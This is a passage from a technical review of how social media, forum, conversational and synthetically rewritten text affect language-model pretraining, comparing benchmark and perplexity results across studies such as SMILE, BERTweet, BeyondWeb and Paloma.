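| Intention to get a flu vaccine | 89.4 | 90.3 | 91.1 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.0 |

Each score is an average over five rounds of fine-tuning. The gap on side effects is well within the variation between rounds, and training on reviews would naturally help a model judge complaints about airlines. The vaccine task, however, has no such connection to restaurants and shops. Dai and colleagues suggest that tweets may be too short to learn from well, and that forum-like text may lie in the middle of the range of social media language, close to all the other kinds.

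The researchers also looked for a low-compute way to predict which pretraining text would help. Across six BERT models and twelve tasks, extra pretraining helped more when the pretraining text and the task used similar words and short phrases, with a correlation of 0.52. The variety of words in the pretraining text did not correlate with the benefit.

### Transfer to general language tasks

Handling standard English is a harder test for a model trained on posts. Bashlovkina and colleagues tested their models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites of language-understanding tasks, and reported the results in an appendix. The last column of this table omits the two SuperGLUE tasks with the fewest questions, for reasons given below.

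| Pretraining text | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SuperGLUE without the two smallest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 83.82 | 62.58 | 65.8 |
| Reddit only | 84.13 | 63.70 | 65.5 |
| 20% C4, then 80% social | 82.94 | 62.69 | 64.0 |
| All social | 82.79 | 59.88 | 62.7 |
| Twitter only | 82.08 | 57.63 | 61.0 |
| Facebook only | 80.12 | 59.88 | 61.0 |

The paper gives the Reddit model's SuperGLUE average as 62.42, but the listed task scores average 63.70. This correction puts the Reddit model ahead of the C4 model on both suites.

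Replacing all of the web text with posts lowered the average score by one point on GLUE and 2.7 points on SuperGLUE. These drops are modest for a model trained on no C4, which suggests that most of what these tasks require is available in informal text. However, posts in general did not improve performance on edited text, and only Reddit raised either average by more than a fraction of a point.

These numbers are noisy, and the researchers reported only one result per model. In COPA, a SuperGLUE task, the model must choose which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Random guessing would score 50, and the six models scored between 45 and 55. Those scores evidently come from COPA's validation set, which has only 100 questions. Another task, CommitmentBank, has 56 validation questions, and the models answered between 59% and 80% of them correctly. Without these two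 tasks, the Reddit model falls just behind the C4 model, and the mixed model goes from a tiny lead over C4 to 1.8 points behind it. Fine-tuning adds more uncertainty. One task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, appears in both suites, and the C4 model scored 76.5 on it after fine-tuning on GLUE but 68.6 after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE.

The models differed by enough to take seriously on two individual tasks, ReCoRD and CoLA. In ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task with thousands of questions, the model reads a news article and fills in a missing name in a statement about it. The C4 model got 74.6% right, the mixed model 69.2%, the Reddit model 69.0% and the Twitter model 63.6%. This is the only test that plainly involves long edited text, and C4 had a clear advantage on it over every kind of social text. In CoLA, a GLUE task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The Facebook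 model scored 32.2, compared with 50.5 for C4 and 52.1 for Reddit, and this accounts for most of its low GLUE average.

A mixture with one-fifth social media text was enough for almost all of the gain on SMILE, so a developer would most want to know how that mixture affects GLUE and SuperGLUE. The appendix by Bashlovkina and colleagues reports those benchmarks only for the mixture with four-fifths social media text, where scores fell by one or two points. The drop at one-fifth is probably much smaller, since that model was trained on four times as much C4.

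Dai and colleagues found a similar small loss. On four tasks made of scientific papers and clinical notes, BERT averaged 68.6, compared with 68.1 after extra training on reviews and 67.9 after extra training on tweets. Both of the further-trained models had also learned from BERT's original books and encyclopedia articles, so the loss must be a kind of forgetting rather than the result of a shortage of edited text.

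### Why Reddit might differ from Twitter

Post length is the most likely reason that Reddit did so much better than Twitter on general tasks. The tweets in BERTweet's training data average 25 tokens, while Guo and Sarker report that Reddit comments usually exceeded their model's 128-token limit, so they split them into blocks. Isolated posts may teach a model little about using long context, which would explain why the Twitter model in the SMILE appendix fell furthest behind on tasks with long passages. Besides trailing far behind on ReCoRD, it scored 61.0 on MultiRC, a test of questions about a paragraph, against 70.6 for Reddit and 71.3 for C4. On GLUE, where most items are a sentence or two, it was less than two points behind C4.

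Content could also explain part of the difference. Many Reddit comments explain something or argue a case, so they resemble the material of a reasoning test more than a reaction to a football match does. Bashlovkina and colleagues did not train a model on Reddit comments cut to the length of tweets, which would have separated the effect of length from that of content. Either length or content could also explain the advantage that Dai and colleagues found for reviews over tweets.

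"Social media text" is too broad a category for deciding what to train on. On GLUE, the gap between the Reddit and Facebook models was four times the gap between C4 and all the platforms combined.

### Size and training time as substitutes

BERTweet (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) was the first large English model trained only on tweets. It uses the architecture and training method of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on 160 gigabytes of books, news, Wikipedia and web text. Its training made 40 passes over 850 million tweets, or 80 gigabytes of text. BERTweet outscored the RoBERTa model of the same size on all seven sets of labelled tweets. It scored 56.5 against RoBERTa's 52.2 at finding unusual names, 74.6 against 71.0 at detecting irony, and 73.2 against 71.6 at classifying sentiment.

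The researchers also tried rewriting slang into standard spelling before giving the text to the models. Most scores fell slightly, including those of the models trained on edited text, which supports Eisenstein's objection that doing this destroys information.

A larger RoBERTa closed some of the gap. It beat BERTweet at finding names on both datasets for this task (55.4 against 52.1, and 56.9 against 56.5), but BERTweet still led by about a point on irony and sentiment. Finding names depends on knowledge of the world, which a larger model can pick up from any text, while irony depends more on how people write on Twitter.

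In SMILE, Bashlovkina and colleagues made a more extreme comparison. They tested a T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained only on C4 for about four times as many steps as their best small model. The small model had a fiftieth of the parameters and a training mix that was 80% social text. Their average scores were practically the same, at 66.82 for the large model and 66.63 for the small one. The large model was better at judging stance (77.0 against 73.2) and writing titles for Reddit posts (32.9 against 29.0), while the small one was better at labelling emotions in Reddit comments (55.6 against 50.5) and predicting emoji (37.4 against 35.4).

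Increasing a model's size can therefore make up for a lack of social media text, at least on average. A large model might still benefit from such text, but Bashlovkina and colleagues did not train an 11-billion-parameter model on posts, so they could not tell how much it would have gained. They also left open the question of the size at which such training stops being worthwhile.

Training time has a similar effect. In Guo and Sarker's tests on 40 social media tasks, RoBERTa beat the original BERT on 35, BERTweet on 33, and their own model on 30. Their model had the most varied social media text of the three but trained for only 100,000 steps, a fifth as many as RoBERTa. A thoroughly trained general model was about as good on social media as a specialised one, and better than a specialised one with too little training. Many early claims about the value of social media text rest on comparisons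 with the original BERT, which was a weak baseline.

### Knowing the style or knowing the subject

Understanding posts about medicines requires knowing both medical vocabulary and slang. In one tweet from a standard collection, the writer complains that two drugs together "zombified me", and a program that monitors side effects should extract the word "zombified". Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues compared 19 models on this task in *Extensive Evaluation of Transformer-based Architectures for Adverse Drug Events Extraction* (2023). They used tweets and longer posts from a patient forum, and fine-tuned every model thirty times.

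| Model | Main pretraining text | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet (large version) | Tweets | 73.57 | 78.28 |
| PubMedBERT | Medical papers | 70.63 | 79.18 |
| EnDR-BERT | General text, then health comments by consumers | 70.64 | 80.57 |
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 70.43 | 78.76 |

The model trained on tweets beat the model trained on medical papers by almost three points on tweets, but trailed it by one point on forum posts, which are longer and closer to standard English. Consistent with this, the models trained only on medical text all missed side effects described in colloquial terms, such as "puking" and "passing out".

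Scaboro and colleagues used the large version of BERTweet, which has 354 million parameters to PubMedBERT's 108 million. They found that larger models generally did better on both collections, so size could explain much of its lead over PubMedBERT on tweets. The original BERT is a fairer comparison because it is about as big as PubMedBERT. The two did equally well on tweets, so pretraining on medical text brought no measurable benefit there over pretraining on books and Wikipedia. EnDR-BERT, whose extra training text matched the task in both subject and style, had the best result on forum posts. It is also larger than BERT, at 177 million parameters, but did no better than BERT on tweets.

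### Small models trained on conversation

More recently, researchers who train small models from scratch have turned from social media to speech, mainly to study how children learn language from so few words. Like informal writing, transcribed conversation has short turns, depends on context and has not been edited for publication.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, gives entrants at most 100 million words to train on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers chose mostly transcribed speech because hearing children get most of their language that way, whereas ordinary training collections are mostly text meant for reading. Speech directed at children made up only 5% of the first collection, and Wikipedia and its simplified English edition made up 25%. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) records that the organisers removed the full Wikipedia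 for the second edition and raised the share of child-oriented material from 39% to 70%.

Entrants using this kind of mixture have built models that capture grammar very accurately. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) tested a small model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers. The model did not communicate well, even after further training with rewards modelled on child development. Like the SMILE runs, this result suggests that conversation works better as part of the training data than as all of it.

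How researchers prepare conversations for training also matters. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) compared about 29 million words of child-directed speech with equal amounts of Wikipedia text, film subtitles and the BabyLM mixture. The researchers treated each conversation as one document and kept the child's side, because the adult's words would be incoherent without the replies. Developers who train models on forum threads must likewise decide whether to keep posts and replies together.

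## Adding and removing forums, conversation and other registers in web training data

In some experiments, researchers sorted the pages of one web crawl by kind and trained otherwise identical text-generating models on different selections. Adding opinion writing or question-and-answer pages raised average benchmark scores by about a point. Adding general discussion forums lowered the average by about as much, at least partly because the forum pages replaced more useful ones.

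### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues took their register-labelled English crawl from a collection called HPLT version 2. They chose a version without the final cleaning steps, because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than of others. A page could have one register label, several or none. They sampled up to 100 billion tokens from each register and trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each sample. Every model processed about 100 billion tokens, so models for small registers were trained on the same pages more than once (about three times for spoken text).

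The researchers tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, with equal weight for each.

| Training text | Typical pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled as both instructions and information | | 46.5 |
| Unsorted crawl | All kinds | 45.7 |
| Description (a subtype of information) | Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7 |
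| Instructions | How-to pages, recipes | 44.7 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 44.1 |
| Information | Wikis, information sites | 43.7 |
| Discussion | Forums | 43.1 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 42.2 |
| News (a subtype of narrative) | News articles | 41.8 |
| Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 35.8 |

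The model trained on the unsorted crawl scored higher than models trained on any one of the nine main registers. The only selection that did better was a hybrid, made of pages that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information. A model trained without forum text, opinion or news can therefore do slightly better on these tests than one trained on everything.

A page's content seems to have mattered more than whether an editor had worked on it. The model trained on news, the most thoroughly edited register in the table, scored lower than the one trained on forums. Narrative, which mixes news with blogs, scored more than two points higher than news alone. Opinion, which includes a lot of informal writing such as customer reviews and personal blogs, did as well as instructions.

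The forum result doesn't cover every kind of informal post, because Myntti and colleagues left out documents of 200 characters or fewer, which would exclude most isolated comments. Their forum model probably learned mainly from longer posts and whole threads, so a model trained on tweet-length text might have done worse.

### Different registers help with different tasks

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These were the clearest:

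| Benchmark | What it tests | Strong registers | Weak registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Information | Instructions |
| ARC (easy and challenge sets) | School science questions | Information | Narrative, on the challenge set |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible ending of a passage | Instructions | |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | Instructions | |
| SIQA | Reasoning about social situations | Narrative, opinion | |
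| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Narrative, opinion | Instructions, information |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday general knowledge | Opinion | Instructions |

Most of these strengths are easy to explain. Instructions describe how to handle physical objects, which is what PIQA asks about, and stories and opinions often describe people's motives. The model trained on spoken text did poorly on average but relatively well on CommonsenseQA. The forum model's rank varied widely across tasks.

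The SIQA ranking is less reliable than some of the others because it depends on small differences. Even the models that improved most on SIQA gained only about three points over the whole of training.

These results explain why mixing registers works, since a register with a mediocre average score can still teach a model something that the others don't. The ranking of registers also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Opinion and narrative would have ranked higher if the suite had contained three tests of social reasoning and one of science. The suite did not measure skill with slang, dialect or conversation.

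### Adding opinion, then forums, then speech

In a second set of runs, Myntti and colleagues started with the best registers and added others one by one. Each run used 100 billion tokens, split equally among the registers in the mixture.

| Mixture | Average score | Mean score of its ingredients when used alone | MMLU | Mean of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, instructions, description | 46.56 | 45.45 | 29.8 | 48.7 |
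| + opinion | 47.51 | 45.25 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| + narrative | 47.23 | 45.03 | 29.6 | 49.4 |
| + discussion forums | 46.36 | 44.70 | 30.2 | 48.4 |
| + spoken | 46.47 | 44.35 | 30.3 | 48.5 |

The last two columns follow from two averages in the paper's appendix. One of them, A, counts MMLU as a single benchmark out of nine. The other, N, counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, which makes 65 tasks in all. The MMLU score is then

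M = (65N − 9A) / 56.

Random guessing on MMLU would score 25, so all these models were only slightly better than chance.

Every mixture beat the unsorted crawl and scored at least a point above the mean of its components. Adding opinion raised the average score by 0.95 points, with gains on both MMLU and the other benchmarks. The researchers also report a large improvement on CommonsenseQA, where training on opinion alone had already done well.

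Adding forums lowered the average by 0.87 points. The researchers say both forums and speech caused significant drops, but their figures show a drop only for forums. When they added spoken text as well, the average rose by 0.11 points. Forums raised the MMLU score by 0.7 points but lowered the mean of the other eight benchmarks by about one point. If the researchers had counted each MMLU subject as a separate task, they would have reported that forums helped.

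The mixture with forums still scored 0.6 points more than the unsorted crawl, and only 0.2 points less than a model trained on FineWeb (46.56), a widely used collection of filtered web pages. A developer could have made forum text a sixth of the mixture and still had a competitive model.

### Whether the forum text did any harm

Adding forums cut the other five ingredients from a combined 100 billion tokens to 83 billion. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the drop in performance, so forum text may be harmful, or it may bring too little benefit to make up for the text it displaces.

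A rough calculation suggests that much of the drop comes from displacing other text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, at the rate seen in Gao and colleagues' runs (one point for 50% more), losing a sixth of the useful text lowers scores by about 0.45 points, half of the observed drop, even if the replacement text has no effect of its own. Adding both forums and speech reduced the rest of the mixture to 71 billion tokens, for which the same rule predicts a loss of 0.83 points. The actual loss was 0.75. Together, the two registers look about as useful for these nine benchmarks as no text at all, but not harmful in themselves.

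The calculation uses a rate from models trained on different data and tested on a partly different set of tasks, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table supports a weaker version of the same conclusion. Forum text alone scored lower than any register already in the mixture, and averaging the single-register scores predicts a drop of 0.33 points when forum text is added. Averaging also predicts a further drop of 0.35 points when spoken text is added, but that drop didn't happen.

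Chance could explain the rest. Myntti and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not measure how much scores vary between identical runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in models of one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Each model was trained three times, with different random starting weights and a different data order each time. For some training collections, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks.

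If each task's score had a standard deviation of two points, the upper end of what Magnusson and colleagues saw, and the errors were independent, an average over nine tasks would have a standard deviation of 0.67 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 0.94 points, which is larger than the drop from adding forums and about equal to the gain from adding opinion. With half as much noise, both changes would be about two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence that adding opinion helps is somewhat stronger than the evidence that adding forums hurts, because the opinion-only model also did well and the gain from adding opinion appeared in more than one part of the benchmark suite.

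### Removing Reddit from a large collection

Magnusson and colleagues also directly tested the effect of one large informal source, Reddit. They trained models on 25 collections, including Dolma 1.7 (an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens) and the same collection without its Reddit subset. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters.

The experiment is well designed for measuring what Reddit contributes, but the researchers were studying how well small training runs predict which collection will be best for a larger model. Their paper doesn't list scores for individual collections, so readers can't tell from it whether removing Reddit helped or hurt. Others can make that comparison with the models and evaluations the researchers released.

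Even three runs with Reddit and three without would clearly detect only a large effect. If the standard deviation on a task is 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, so Reddit would have to change that task's score by more than 3 points. For the average over all ten benchmarks, the threshold falls to about one point if the errors are independent. By the rule from Gao and colleagues' runs, removing a useless source that made up 5% of the tokens would raise the average by only 0.13 points.

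Removing the Reddit subset also leaves a lot of informal text behind. Dolma 1.7 contains several sets of ordinary web pages, including C4 and its own Common Crawl selection, and forum pages can remain in all of them. The list of collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, places the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange in the code-related subset, so the version without Reddit still includes it. Comparing the two collections would therefore show what Reddit adds to a mixture that already contains other discussion. Most developers face the choice of whether to add Reddit to such a mixture, but the comparison is a poor test of informal text in general.

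Magnusson and colleagues ranked the collections using models of 150 million parameters and checked the ranking against models of one billion. Their main finding was that the small models picked the better of two collections in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Results from small models are thus a reasonable guide to somewhat larger ones, but they are most likely to be wrong for pairs with nearly equal scores, such as the mixtures with and without forums. Some tasks were also much less predictable than others, and SIQA was difficult to predict at every size.

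### Question-and-answer pages compared with open discussion

"Forum" covers both pages where people answer someone's question and pages where people simply talk. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Organize the Web*. They built a classifier that sorts web pages into 24 topics and, independently, into 24 formats, such as tutorials, personal blogs, comment sections and question-and-answer forums. They had also planned a format for discussion forums, but merged it with comment sections because the language models that labelled their sample pages were often uncertain which of the two a page was.

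To find out how much of each format to use, the researchers trained 512 very small language models on different mixtures, each with 50 million parameters and one billion training tokens. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate, from a mixture's format shares, how well a language model trained on it would predict the correct answers to benchmark questions. Finally, they searched for the mixture with the best estimated result, limiting each format to at most 6.5 times its natural share.

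The best shares depended on the benchmark. For MMLU, the search favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it strongly favoured tutorials, which is consistent with the strong results for instructions in Myntti and colleagues' runs. The researchers do not single out comment sections as worth increasing for either benchmark. They caution that these shares are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

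They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens to test the new shares. Changing only the formats, with a mixture tuned for both benchmarks, raised the average over nine tasks from 51.6 to 53.4. Changing topics as well raised it to 54.6. The format change clearly hurt only one task, SIQA, where the score fell from 49.9 to 47.4. A mixture tuned for exam questions and physical common sense may contain too little text about people, but SIQA is also an unreliable test for models this small.

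The choice of pages within a format can matter more than the format's share of the training data. Wettig and colleagues studied DCLM-fasttext, a popular quality filter that selects pages resembling a reference set made mostly of chatbot conversations. It kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu, which filters for educational value, and models trained on its selection still had a higher average score (55.1 against 54.2). When the researchers matched DCLM-fasttext's format shares but picked pages at random within each format, they got only 16% of its gain. Most of the gain therefore came from which pages were picked, and this experiment can't show whether the extra comment sections helped at all.

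*BeyondWeb* (2025) tested conversational pages more directly. It used Wettig and colleagues' classifier to find four formats with a back-and-forth structure: audio transcripts, customer support pages, FAQ pages, and question-and-answer forums. These made up 3.67% of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. The study then increased that share while keeping the total at 20 billion tokens, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

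| Share of conversational pages | Average over 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (natural share) | 43.2 |
| 10% | 43.5 |
| 20% | 44.0 |
| 50% | 44.1 |

Scores rose by 0.8 points as the share increased to 20%, then barely changed. The gain is about as large as the score differences between Myntti and colleagues' mixtures and may also be noise, although a steady rise over four mixtures is a little more convincing than a single comparison.

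The score did not fall at 50%, and this is more informative than the gain. Conversational pages had by then replaced almost half of the other text, so if the model had learned nothing from them, the rule used above would predict a fall of about 1.6 points. Token for token, these pages must have been at least as useful as average web pages. In Myntti and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, forum text replaced instructions and descriptions, which are considerably better than average. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, because conversational text can be more useful than the typical web page and still less useful than the best ones.

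The pages in the two experiments also differ. The conversational formats in *BeyondWeb* exclude comment sections, the class where Wettig and colleagues put ordinary discussion forums, but include lists of frequently asked questions, which are usually edited text. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about question-and-answer structure than about slang or casual style, on which it provides little.

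That structure may have helped only because the test prompts looked much like a page of questions and answers, with five solved examples before every test question. The researchers chose this method because they were interested in back-and-forth exchanges. A model can do better on such tests by learning to follow the pattern of the prompt, without gaining any knowledge or improving at other kinds of language. The Reddit-trained T5 model roughly matched its C4 counterpart on general language tasks, which is some evidence that open discussion can also be useful, but researchers fine-tuned that model before every test.

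### Whole threads or separate comments

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), who built Dolma, compared two ways of preparing its Reddit data. Models trained on posts and comments as separate documents did better on benchmark tasks than models trained on comments joined into threads, even though whole threads give the model more context and so should, in theory, be better training material. Dolma therefore stores each post and comment separately.

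This result goes against the theoretical argument for whole threads. One possible reason is that joining comments requires formatting to mark who is speaking, which adds text that is useless elsewhere. Replies also often wander off the subject, so the start of a thread may not help much in predicting the rest. The choice of tasks could matter as well, since most benchmarks used for small models have short questions. It is still unclear whether training on whole threads helps models with long conversations.

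### Rewriting web pages in several styles

Variety was the most consistent source of improvement in the register experiments. Developers can also create it artificially by having a language model rewrite existing web pages, for example as questions and answers, summaries or plain explanations. This changes the form of the text but keeps the facts roughly the same.

*BeyondWeb* measured the effect of rewriting web pages in a controlled comparison of two models with a billion parameters each. One was trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web pages and scored 45.5 on average. The other was trained on the same pages once, plus a rewritten version of them, and scored 49.2. This gain of 3.7 points is about four times what the researchers got from adding natural conversation, although the two experiments used different starting data and slightly different tests. Adding rewritten versions of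 unselected pages to the good ones also helped, with a score of 48.6 against 45.6 for the same combination without rewriting.

Using several styles appears to work better than using one. In longer runs of one trillion tokens, *BeyondWeb* compared RedPajama alone with mixtures in which 40% of the text was synthetic. RedPajama alone scored 50.7. Adding pages rewritten only as questions and answers raised the score to 52.5, a public collection with a wider range of formats raised it to 54.3, and the researchers' own varied method raised it to 57.4. The benefit of the single-style rewrites also levelled off as training went on, while that of the most varied set kept growing. However, these comparisons don't isolate variety, because the question-and-answer rewrites came from ordinary RedPajama pages and the two higher-scoring collections came from pages that had already passed a quality filter.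 The researchers also sell their method as a product.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, separated the effects of two kinds of rewriting. Rephrasing changes a page's wording but keeps its structure. Reformatting turns the page into something else, such as a question with an answer or a comparison. Their method, SynPro, is for developers who have run out of fresh text and would otherwise repeat what they have. Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting model with rewards for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model in training could still learn from. They always kept the original pages in the training data.

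Their main tests of the ingredients used a model with 400 million parameters and 0.8 billion tokens of original text, a tenth of the ideal amount for a model that size.

| Training text | Average of nine tasks | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 46.8 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 26.8 |
| Original and rephrased | 48.1 | 38.3 | 34.2 | 28.1 |
| Original and reformatted | 48.6 | 35.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 |
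| Original, rephrased and reformatted | 50.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 32.8 |
| Fresh pages, no repetition | 51.2 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 32.1 |

As with natural registers, different forms helped with different tasks. Rephrasing produced nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag, and reformatting produced most of the gain on CommonsenseQA. Together they raised the average by 3.5 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. Yu and Xiong estimate that the combination was worth 5.2 times as much fresh text as repetition. A two-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5 to 58.6, more than the 57.8 it reached with fresh pages.

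Some of this benefit could come from knowledge in the rewriting model, which had been trained on far more text than the model being trained. Yu and Xiong tested this by building a rewriter from the 400-million-parameter model that they had trained on repeated pages. With that rewriter, the average was 49.8, compared with 50.3 for the usual one. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on a rewriter trained on more text, though the reward for good writing and the faithfulness checks still relied on other models. The rewriter also had to be trained to stay faithful to the source. Only 35% of an untrained rewriter's reformatted pages were faithful, compared with 96% after training.

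The improvement also extended to text unlike the training pages. Yu and Xiong tested models of 1.1 billion parameters on three held-out collections. Compared with repetition, rewriting lowered perplexity by 8% on pages from the same source as the training data, 11% on C4 and 14% on the Pile, an older collection that draws on many different sources and is the most varied of the three. These results are some of the best evidence that variety of form helps a model with unfamiliar kinds of text.

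Yu and Xiong's results are weaker evidence about informal text. They report one loss for the whole Pile, which doesn't show how the models did on its more casual parts, and none of their tasks involves slang or dialect. Their rephraser also corrects grammar and removes leftover web page debris. If a developer ran a forum through it and discarded the original, the training data would keep the advice but lose much of how people there write. Rewriting can supply question-and-answer structure and many wordings of the same fact, two of the benefits that forums might offer, but nonstandard spelling, local usage and new slang still have to come from the people who use them.

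## How well models predict text from many online communities

The benchmarks in the register experiments contain little slang, chat or dialect. Perplexity tests can cover all three because they need only a sample of text, without questions or labelled answers. In these tests, models trained only on filtered web pages were sometimes extremely bad at predicting particular kinds of text, while models trained on several sources were much more consistent across kinds of text. It is less clear how much of that consistency comes from informal text, or whether it improves task scores.

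### A small example

A few very improbable tokens can affect perplexity more than all the others combined. Suppose a post has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. Their natural logarithms add up to −8.32, so the perplexity is exp(8.32/4), or 8. If the last token were part of an unfamiliar username, with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would be 89, even though the model predicted the other three tokens just as well.

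The original four probabilities multiply to 1/4096, which is 12 bits of surprise. If the post is 16 bytes long, that is 0.75 bits per byte.

### Chat, forums and e-mail in the Pile

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) made an early case for training on diverse sources. Their collection combines 22 sources, including chat logs from channels about the Ubuntu operating system, comments from the technology site Hacker News, and e-mails from the energy company Enron. They trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes of text. One was trained on the Pile, one on unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The table gives bits per byte on held-out text, where lower is better.

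| Test text | Share of the Pile | Pile model | Unfiltered web model | Filtered web model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu chat | 0.88% | 1.41 | 1.57 | 2.12 |
| Hacker News comments | 0.62% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| Enron e-mails | 0.14% | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | 0.82 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| Wikipedia | 1.53% | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| arXiv research papers | 8.96% | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.82 |

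The Pile model had the best result on all 22 sources, but it had also trained on other text from each of them. The comparison therefore shows that training on a kind of text helps a model predict more of it, but gives little evidence about transfer to unseen platforms. Even small shares of the training data made a difference. E-mails made up 0.14% of the Pile, and the Pile model's score on them was 21% lower (lower is better) than the unfiltered web model's.

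Training on the Pile helped with edited text at least as much as with informal text. Compared with the model trained on unfiltered web pages, the Pile model needed 10% fewer bits to encode chat and 11% fewer for Hacker News, but 13% fewer for Wikipedia and 37% fewer for research papers. Unfiltered web pages presumably already contain a lot of conversation, which may explain the smaller gains on informal text.

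Filtering the web text affected how well models predicted Ubuntu chat more than including the Pile's chat logs in training did. On this chat, the gap between the unfiltered web model and the filtered one, trained on CC-100, was more than three times the gap between the unfiltered model and the Pile model. The unfiltered model also did better than the filtered one on 21 of the 22 sources, all except film and television subtitles. CC-100's developers had scored pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia and discarded those with very high or very low perplexity. Gao, Biderman and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the variety.

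A much larger model could partly make up for missing informal text. The largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model trained mainly on web pages and books, scored 0.99 on Ubuntu chat and 0.95 on Hacker News, better than the small Pile model on both. But on the Enron e-mails it scored 1.02, clearly worse than the small model's 0.83, although it had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### Six collections and hundreds of communities

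Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, tested models on far more kinds of text. The revised version of their benchmark covers 546 domains from 16 sources. A domain is the writing of people who share a social setting. In practice, the benchmark identifies these settings by the available labels, such as website, academic field or forum.

The informal domains include the 100 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with the most posts, ranging from general questions to support for depression. Two sets of tweets represent African American and White-aligned English. The benchmark also includes text from Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the alt-right, from the politics board of 4chan, and from nine "manosphere" forums, which share a masculinist ideology. The researchers chose these last three because earlier studies had found a lot of hate speech in them.

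Bhagia and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each. Three used only pages from Common Crawl, drawn from three collections: C4, the English part of mC4, and the more heavily deduplicated RefinedWeb. The other three used the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as books, code and academic papers. All six models had the same tokenizer, and the researchers fixed the order of the training data. Except in the code data, they also deleted every training document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 words or symbols with the test text. This removed 2.8% of the documents in the Pile and less than 1% in each of the other collections.

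The models trained only on Common Crawl were much less consistent across domains. In an early version of the benchmark that included the Pile's sources, the mC4 and RefinedWeb models each had a perplexity above 10,000 on Ubuntu chat but in the low tens on the Pile's other sources. The C4 model had a similar spike on arXiv papers, at 8,056.

How researchers average the domains affects how bad this looks. If a model has a perplexity of 10,000 on one domain and 20 on each of 21 others, the plain average is 474. Pooling equal amounts of text from each domain gives only 27, because pooling averages the logarithms of the perplexities. The Common Crawl models also did noticeably worse on a pooled measure, but most of the text in that measure came from outside Common Crawl, which put them at a disadvantage.

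Some models got worse on some domains with more training. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model's perplexity rose on 65 domains and the mC4 model's on 43. The other four models had only six such cases in total. The mC4 model may have got worse on one of its domains because word filters had removed pages that discuss dating and sexuality.

RefinedWeb's model also trained only on Common Crawl, but it rarely got worse with more training, so web pages as such are a less likely cause of the other models' decline. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that RefinedWeb's cleaning rules may have kept material that the other two collections lost. RefinedWeb's developers blocked adult content by web address, while C4's also used a list of banned words.

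The spikes are consistent with the bound on an ideal model's extra loss, since that bound covers only the kinds of text in the model's training data. Ubuntu chat logs are very long, so they make up only about one in 10,000 of the Pile's documents. Even that share would limit the extra loss for a whole log to ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which is negligible per token.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports the same comparison of six collections, and some of the same researchers were involved. The model trained on Dolma nearly matched the Pile model's average perplexity, although web pages make up about 81% of Dolma and only 28% of the Pile. This fits the prediction that most of the gain from a new source comes from the first small share of it. However, the early version of the benchmark included test text from both collections, so both models had some advantage on their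 own kinds of text.

### How much of this is due to Reddit

Dolma is the only one of the six collections with a separate Reddit subset, which supplies 3% of its tokens. Models trained on The Pile and RedPajama were also steady across the 100 subreddits, with a nearly constant gap between them. A model evidently doesn't need a separate Reddit subset to predict different subreddits consistently, though having one could still lower its perplexity on all of them.

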